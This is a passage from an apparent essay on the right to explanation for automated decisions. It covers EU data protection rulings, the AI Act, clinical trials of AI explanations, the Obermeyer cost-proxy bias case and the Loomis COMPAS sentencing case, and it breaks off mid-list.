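Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a partial solution. In some US cases, including those about employment and housing, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender is enough to require the decision-maker to explain the process. In the example, a difference of ten percentage points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it would be reasonable to ask the employer about it. However, calculating the difference requires data on all 2,000 applicants, so the employer would have to make the comparison, or let an auditor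 make it, before anyone complained.

Even that would miss some harms, such as the organ allocation program's penalty for drivers of red sports cars, which only someone who read the program would have noticed. It is reasonable to require suspicion before an individual can demand that an institution spend time on her case. But the institution shouldn't wait for suspicion before examining its own model, because the harms that are hardest to suspect most need a routine check.

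### The moral case for explanations

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a moral right to explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. The interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people and are hard to leave, such as the courts or the labour market. Before a decision, someone who knows the rules can plan with them in mind. Afterwards, she can recognise a mistake and hold the decision-maker to account. The warehouse applicant could do both if she knew the employer's rule and the reasons for it, even if she didn't know how the software is built.

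Seth Lazar, another philosopher, starts from the duties of those who hold power. As *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises his view, automated systems increasingly determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they will get. He concludes that those who design and deploy these systems owe the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to judge whether this power is legitimate.

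The two views differ about who should receive the explanation. Vredenburgh's argument supports explaining a refusal to the person refused. On Lazar's view, a company that explained every refusal perfectly might still owe the public an account of who chose its criteria and by what right. An applicant who doesn't care why she was turned down could give up her own claim to an explanation, but not the public's.

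One objection to a general right to explanation is that it is too demanding. An employer that receives 10,000 applications and spends 15 minutes explaining each decision needs 2,500 hours. If it instead publishes its rules and explains individual decisions on request, and 2 per cent of applicants ask, the explanations take only 50 hours. Abiri suggests a similar compromise for systems whose individual outputs nobody can explain. The institution would publish stable principles about what the system is meant to do, send short plain-language letters when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a review that ends with reasons. Explaining on request can't replace routine checks, though, because people who suspect nothing won't ask.

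A more fundamental objection is that explanations of AI don't achieve what reasons achieve in law. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, argue that a duty to give reasons improves decisions because the decision-maker feels social pressure to decide well, and that it shows respect to the person affected because another human being is answering them. A model feels no pressure, and it is doubtful whether an automatically generated text shows anyone respect. They argue that explanation tools are very good at strengthening a system's authority by making people trust it. Without the other functions of reason-giving, this is dangerous, because people may come to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

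Explanations can mislead, and this is also a problem for Abiri's approach, which measures legitimacy by whether people believe that power is exercised rightfully. A misleading explanation could produce that belief. But the argument about pressure leaves out the people responsible for the model. An employer that has to explain its screening rules to a court may hesitate to adopt a rule against older applicants, even though the software itself doesn't respond to pressure.

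Wasserman Rozen and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that explanations help people defend themselves. Mansi and colleagues describe a study of public defenders who had access to performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against the software, partly because they didn't understand how people develop and use it. They also cite evidence that judges don't find counterfactual explanations intuitive. People's ability to defend themselves may therefore depend as much on a lawyer, a union or a case worker as on the explanation.

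### The right to explanation in EU data protection law

European law contains the most developed duties to explain automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data in the European Union. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

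Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, if such a decision has been made, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She doesn't have to give a reason for asking, so the GDPR doesn't require suspicion. Other articles require institutions to tell people that they use automated decision-making, so she doesn't have to find out for herself.

The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which isn't binding by itself. Scholars argued for years about whether the regulation created such a right, but two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled the question.

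The earlier ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency it concerned. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since any harm came from the independent decisions of the lenders that used its scores. According to the National Law Review, the Court rejected this argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract. In this case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was too low.

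The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. It therefore placed the duty to explain on the agency, which has that information.

Institutions that involve a person in the decision can still fall outside the Court's ruling. A doctor who examines the patient after a sepsis alert and makes up her own mind probably isn't drawing strongly on the score in the Court's sense, but a loan officer who always follows the score probably is, even if the bank calls the decision hers. For cases between these extremes, a court would need evidence of how often staff depart from the score and why.

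### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

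The Court held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It added that a complicated system doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A national court could, however, accept an account of the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

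The table applies the ruling to several answers a company might give. The assessments of the first and fourth answers are inferences from the Court's reasoning.

| Answer | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|
| A computer assessed your credit | No, because it doesn't describe how the company used her data |
| A complex formula | Not by itself |
| A record of every step in the calculation | Not by itself |
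| The average weight of each factor across all customers | Probably not by itself, because another factor may have decided her case |
| The data used, and how far different data would have changed the result | A national court may find this enough |

Before this ruling, some courts required companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. Górski cites a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian federal court. In his example of how such weights can mislead, income accounts for half the weight in a model overall, but a particular applicant's credit history decides her case.

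The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses described earlier. The ruling does not specify which changes the company must mention, so a lender could still choose a true answer that leaves out gender. But the company must explain the principles "actually applied", which rules out an account that merely sounds plausible. CK's case shows why this requirement matters, because the explanation she received contradicted the decision. The Court held that the company would have to explain the difference between the score it sent her and the assessment behind the refusal.

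The Court treated mistakes in the data as a separate matter, covered by the right to a copy of it. This seems sensible because, as Aisha's mortgage example showed, a person finds a wrong entry more easily by looking at her record than by studying a counterfactual.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a trade secret.

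The CJEU found that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general rule. A company that wants to withhold a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Protecting the secret can't justify withholding all information.

The conflict between secrecy and explanation is limited, because a company's secret is usually its exact formula, and the Court doesn't consider a complex formula a good explanation anyway. Telling CK which facts counted against her, and what difference other facts would have made, reveals much less. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to checking whether the explanation is true, because that may require the real formula. A court can examine the formula in confidence, but only after someone has brought a case, and few people would pursue one for years over a phone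 contract. In CK's case, an Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its assessment properly. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### The AI Act and the duties that have been postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by how risky their uses are. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including ones in employment, credit, education and law enforcement. The high-risk category also includes AI in some products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

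Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to make those systems transparent enough that the institutions using them can interpret the output correctly. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities, limits and accuracy. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to trust it too much, and overriding it. Neither article entitles a patient or applicant to an explanation.

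Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in the procedure behind a decision about her, and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an institution bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the article also helps people whose case was decided by a person with a model's advice. For example, a recruiter might explain that a model ranked 400 applicants, that he read the top 50 applications, and that this applicant came 212th. That describes the model's role well, but the applicant still wouldn't know why she was ranked 212th.

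In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the bodies that assess systems were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14.

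It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on its face the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't take effect for the Annex III list until December 2027. An institution could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then. A person who wants an explanation now is therefore safer relying on the GDPR if the decision about her was fully automated or rested heavily on a score.

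For loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive will soon matter more than Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to explanation. Górski argues that the directive provides one for credit assessments. It entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so borrowers don't need to show that the lender relied strongly on a score.

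| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they have to explain | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Institution to decision subject | The decision, with enough about the model's working to make it understandable | Applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Institution to decision subject | Nothing directly, but the right to contest requires reasons for the decision | Applies |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider to institution | The model | Postponed |
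| AI Act Article 14 | Provider and institution to the people who oversee the system | The model, as far as they need to understand it to override it | Postponed |
| AI Act Article 86 | Institution to decision subject | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed by name, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender to borrower | The decision, including the role of automated processing | Applies from 20 November 2026 |

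### Whether the law needs technical explanations at all

Górski argues that people affected by a decision need a justification, and that technical explanations serve developers. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge has to show that the facts and the law support her ruling. Nobody expects her to describe the brain activity behind it, even though her mood or intuition may have influenced it.

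In his view, a bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. Neither numerical weights nor source code would do this. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of highlights showing which passages of a text had most influenced a model. EU guidelines on automated decisions support part of his case. They recommend telling people what kinds of data an institution used, why it considers those data relevant, and how it built the profile and used it in the decision. Most of this information concerns the procedure around the model.

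His argument fits the Court's refusal to accept a complex formula as an explanation, but it fits less well with the requirement to describe the principles actually applied. A bank could write an excellent justification based on an applicant's income when the model had rejected her because of her address. The justification might be sound, since a careful loan officer would also have refused her, but it would hide the fact she most needed in order to complain. Judges' stated reasons can hide their real ones too, but nobody can practically rerun a judge's decision with a different address, while an institution can rerun a model's in seconds.

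Górski suggests that language models could eventually write such justifications from the details of a case and the output of technical tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. This would make it practical to give everyone reasons. It would also make it easy to produce persuasive reasons for any decision, so an authority would need to compare a sample of the justifications with what the decision model had done.

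## Explaining clinical decisions

Alex John London defended opaque models partly by pointing to drugs such as lithium, which doctors can prescribe without knowing how it works because trials have shown that it does. But a doctor still has to check whether the trials included similar patients, whether this patient's kidneys can clear the drug, and whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines. If a model recommends lithium, the doctor also has to notice when that recommendation is wrong for the patient.

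Clinicians don't want an explanation for every output. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one nurse saw less need for an explanation when a system assigns a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia, which staff might confuse with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Another nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. These are opinions, but several trials have tested whether explanations help.

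### Biased models and heatmaps

The best-known trial is by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions.

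Three of those six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

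| Help from the model | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not clearly help clinicians catch the biased model's errors. The estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a benefit at the top of that range would have offset less than two thirds of the damage.

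A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not why. If it highlights the bones, a clinician has to realise that bones are little help in diagnosing pneumonia, and then guess that the model is using them as a sign of age. If it highlights the lung, the model may have detected an infection or an irrelevant pattern in the same place.

Other imaging studies have found a similar difference between right and wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues on chest X-rays. Doctors did better with explanations that marked features of the patient's own image than with explanations that showed typical examples, but this advantage came from cases in which the AI was right. In those cases, their accuracy was about 93 per cent with marked features and 85 per cent with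 typical examples. When the AI was wrong, it was about 24 per cent with marked features and 26 per cent with typical examples. The experiment had no group that saw the advice alone, so it can't show what either kind of explanation adds.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of 51 studies at low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the system also highlighted the areas that influenced its prediction. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons worked through the conditions in a fixed order, some of the overall improvement may have come from practice or a second look.

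### Prescribing in intensive care

Errors are harder to define in treatment than in diagnosis. Patients with sepsis, for example, often need fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but experts disagree about the best doses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to use a computer to prescribe both for 16 patients. The doctors had no help for some patients. For others, they saw either what colleagues had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the facts that had influenced it most.

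The AI recommendation moved the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour without the list of facts explaining it and 85 ml with the list, so the explanation did not make the advice more influential. Some doctors said the listed facts didn't seem physiologically plausible. How useful a doctor found the explanations also didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. The study had no correct dose to compare with, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch an error.

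Festor, Nagendran and colleagues addressed this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) by making some recommendations clearly dangerous. They put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A screen showed each recommendation with four explanations, including the most influential facts and the predicted change in mortality.

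The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent including the cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They did far better than the clinicians who used Jabbour's biased models, probably because the doses were extreme and a physician could see from the patient's condition that they were wrong. A moderately wrong dose would be harder to spot.

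The explanations don't seem to have helped the physicians much in catching errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians had looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Because every physician saw explanations, the study could not measure how many errors they would have caught without them.

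The physicians also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. If a hospital's system made 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. A useful explanation would have to help doctors stop fewer safe recommendations and let fewer unsafe ones through.

### Explanations that doctors can check

Explanations written by a language model have shown more encouraging results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with text and images. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best results, about 12 per cent better than working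 alone and 7 per cent better than seeing only the diagnosis. The researchers believe it helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

This fits the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help when people can check them easily. If the model writes that a mass has a smooth edge, a radiologist can check that against the image without knowing whether the sentence describes how the model reached its diagnosis. An explanation can therefore be useful to a clinician without being faithful, although an auditor looking for bias could not rely on an unfaithful one.

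Explanations written by language models may help experts more than lay people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation, including text from language models, on skin diagnoses. Lay people became more inclined to accept the AI's answer uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. A hospital should therefore be careful about giving patients an explanation that it tested only on doctors.

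*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Of the 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence, three still found problems such as over-reliance. So explanations can help clinicians catch errors, but a hospital can't assume that a particular explanation will. The most relevant test would be to give its own staff wrong advice with and without the explanation.

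### A sepsis tool that suggests tests

A hospital can also change what the model contributes, so that the clinician has less to explain. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Shao Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians why they had stopped using the sepsis predictor in their electronic records. The tool suggested a final decision but didn't help with the earlier work, such as forming hypotheses and gathering data.

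Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, SepsisLab, to support that earlier work. It predicts how a patient's risk of sepsis will develop, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. For example, suppose a patient's predicted score lies between 20 and 60 and the alert threshold is 35. The system might suggest a white blood cell count because the result would probably move the whole range above or below the threshold.

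The doctor can then explain her diagnosis using the test result and the patient's condition, as Buijsman recommends for decisions that involve opaque systems. She can ignore how the network computed the range, but she needs to know why the system suggests this test rather than another, what the range means, and which conditions the model doesn't cover. For example, a test that separates high from low sepsis risk may not help rule out internal bleeding.

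The model still has some influence under this design, because the doctor sees its predicted risk. If the model wrongly predicts a low risk with little uncertainty, the range will be narrow and the system won't suggest a test, so the error could go unnoticed. To find such errors, the hospital would have to check patients who developed sepsis without the system having suggested a test. Six clinicians evaluated the prototype and found it promising, but the study did not measure diagnoses or patients' health.

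### An independent reader in breast screening

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. At a hospital in Stockholm, Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI could replace one of them. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an image, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further examination.

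| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists, by the standard the researchers had set in advance. But both radiologists read every image, so the trial doesn't show how a radiologist would behave if she knew the only other reader was an AI.

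The AI system's independence removes one of the problems in Jabbour's trial. A radiologist who reads the image before seeing the AI's opinion can't follow its mistake at that stage, and she doesn't need an explanation to do her own reading. She needs one later, when the readers discuss images they disagree on. In a 2025 analysis of the screening trial, Dembrower and colleagues found that 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by AI were recalled after discussion, compared with 14.2 per cent of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22 per cent of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent in the other group.

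Radiologists may have been very good at dismissing the AI's false alarms, or they may have dismissed some cancers because they couldn't see what the AI had detected. The figures alone don't show which happened. Marking the suspicious area would help them examine it. A record of how often such marks turn out to be cancer would help them decide what to do when they see nothing there.

Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, studied breast screening and cancer treatment meetings and found that staff constantly make themselves accountable to one another and to their organisation. A colleague can rephrase her reasons when she sees a puzzled look, but a fixed heatmap does not change. Procter and colleagues add that clinicians draw on an AI system's account when they give their own. In the screening discussion, the radiologists who decide against a recall therefore need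 reasons that they themselves can defend.

The larger MASAI trial in Sweden instead used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. The AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, so they include cancers that the screening missed. The difference was not statistically significant, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse.

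Screening suits the argument from reliability because missed cancers often become apparent within a few years. A woman who is recalled can learn what the further images or biopsy show, and neither she nor her doctor needs to understand the network. The programme still has to explain who chose the score that triggers a second reading, how many cancers it misses in different groups of women, and whether a new version of the software performs as well as the one in the trial. These explanations matter most for women with low scores, who get one reader instead of two and usually never hear about it.

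### The care programme that predicted cost

Outcome checks work only if the institution measures the right outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a model that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for a programme offering more attention from nurses and more appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent were considered automatically, and doctors could refer others.

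The model, which did not use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients above the automatic threshold had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients above it. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients in that group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

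Suppose a Black patient has diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease but has rarely been able to take time off work to see a doctor. Her low predicted cost keeps her out of the programme. Her doctor could get true answers to all three kinds of question and still miss the problem.

| Question | True answer | What the doctor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Why was she not selected? | She had few visits and low costs last year | Her illnesses are under control |
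| What would have had to differ? | Two more hospital stays | She isn't ill enough yet |
| What if she were white? | The score would be the same, because the model doesn't use race | The model treats her fairly |

The last answer is especially misleading. Changing her race on the form leaves her past visits unchanged, although those visits might have been different if she had been white. A causal model could represent that effect, but someone would first have to suspect that access to care mattered.

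Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the model's scores with a separate measure of health. Testing the model against its own target would not have revealed it, because the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, argue more generally that a feature's weight depends on how well it served the goal that people set during training, so reasons for the weight have to refer back to those people's decisions. Here, the choice to predict cost was the decision that needed explaining.

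The manufacturer could have disclosed what the score predicted in one sentence: "This score predicts next year's spending." A doctor could then have given the score less weight for a patient who rarely sought care. But disclosure alone might not have alarmed the health system, because cost is easy to measure and tends to rise with illness. The health system also needed to know how far cost differed from need, and for which patients. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent without changing how the model's scores were explained.

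### US and EU rules for medical software

US law makes a clinician's ability to check software part of the definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
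3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and patients. It also recommends that they describe the inputs, the logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing in plain language, and point out missing information about the patient. The FDA doubts that a professional can independently review a recommendation when she has to act at once. Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option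 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the developer may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. A mammography system counts as a device however well its outputs are explained, because it analyses images. Developers therefore have something close to a choice between software that professionals can check and software that regulators check. London would probably be comfortable with the second option.

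Jabbour's trial exposes a weakness in the first route. The fourth condition concerns what a professional can review, but clinicians in the trial who could see a misleading model's heatmap still followed its advice. The FDA's list is better than a heatmap in one respect, because a full description of a model's logic and data should include what the model was built to predict. A developer who followed the list would have had to disclose that the care programme's score predicted cost.

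The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption for software that clinicians can check. Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in risk class IIa, but it is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and in III, the strictest class, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess software in all three classes before the manufacturer can sell it.

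The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence, keep monitoring the product after sale, and give users instructions that cover its purpose, performance and remaining risks. These duties resemble the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning recommend, but they do not entitle a doctor to reasons for a particular output. The AI Act adds further duties for such devices, but the EU has postponed them.

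### What the patient must be told

Device law mostly governs what manufacturers tell regulators and clinicians, while the law and ethics of informed consent mainly determine what clinicians must tell patients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

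Under this test, a patient can consent to lithium without learning how it works. He needs to know what it is likely to do for him, that too much is toxic, that he will need blood tests, and what other treatments he could try. A patient deciding about an operation can likewise ignore how a network combined his data to estimate his risk, but he would probably want to know if its makers had hardly tested it on people like him.

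McDermid and colleagues distinguish between explanations that people receive before, during and after a prediction, and list informing consent among the reasons for wanting an explanation. An explanation for consent has to come before the treatment and include the goals behind the recommendation. Theunissen and Browning warn that value judgements in a system's design can lead to paternalism or overtreatment. If a cancer model ranks treatments only by how long patients survive, a patient who cares more about staying at home needs to know this, even if every prediction is accurate.

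Scholars and lawmakers disagree about whether doctors must always tell patients when they use AI. In *Data over dialogue* (2023), Hatherley expects medical AI to harm trust and communication between clinicians and patients. Yet in a later article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, he rejected a general duty to disclose its use. He thought that no such duty followed from the risks, patients' rights, their autonomy or the relevance of the information, and that institutions might use disclosure to avoid responsibility for harm. By contrast, Texas law has since September 2025 required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

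Hatherley's worry is reasonable if disclosure is only a line on a form. Theunissen and Browning cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that a consent form reassures patients because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its training, certification and oversight. A notice that "we use AI" can't create that trust. But it lets patients ask questions they would not otherwise have thought of, and mentioning the model takes little time. The case for disclosure is strongest when the model largely determines the advice, and weaker when it only prompted a blood test whose result the doctor interpreted.

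Patients may care more about results than explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to prefer interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This supports leaving out technical detail, but not the reasons for a recommendation. A doctor who recommends surgery should be able to say what is wrong, what the operation may achieve, what the alternatives are and how sure she is. If she can only say that the computer recommended it, she doesn't yet know enough to ask for the patient's consent.

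## Explaining bail, sentencing and parole decisions

A defendant can't refuse a sentence the way a patient can refuse treatment if the doctor's reasons are unconvincing. Judges are therefore expected by law to explain how a sentence serves the purposes of sentencing, so that the defendant and a higher court can check the reasoning.

A risk score doesn't fit easily into such an explanation, because it describes a group. Suppose 60 of every 100 past defendants with a certain score committed another crime. The score can't show whether a new defendant is like those 60 or the other 40. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes an example from the state's corrections department. A young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent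 offence.

Judges generalise from groups, as statistical models do. A judge who expects a man to miss his next hearing because he missed the last three is relying on what she knows about other people. So a score isn't a worse prediction just because it is statistical. The man can dispute or explain the missed hearings, because they are things he did. But a statistical model may also raise his predicted risk for being 20, which he isn't responsible for. A judge may instead treat his age as a reason for leniency, since young people are less to blame for what they do. Risk also has little to do with how much punishment someone deserves.

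### What Loomis asked to see

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in 2013 with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool sold by Northpointe. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on three scales, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

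Loomis asked how COMPAS weighed the facts about him and turned them into scores, but Northpointe regards that method as a trade secret. He argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of the scores without knowing the method, that using a prediction about a group had denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS shouldn't use gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. Under the ruling, defendants were entitled to see the model's inputs and output, but Northpointe could keep the calculation secret.

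The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, shows why this may not be enough. As the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017, he found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down. But he didn't know how much weight the question carried, so he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Someone with access to the software could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score without revealing the formula.

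The dispute about gender had a similar cause. Loomis claimed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state claimed that COMPAS compared men only with other men. Neither side could prove its account. The court decided that using gender was acceptable either way because doing so made the predictions more accurate.

### The limits and the five warnings

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can safely live in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that

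1. Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
2. the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
3. some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
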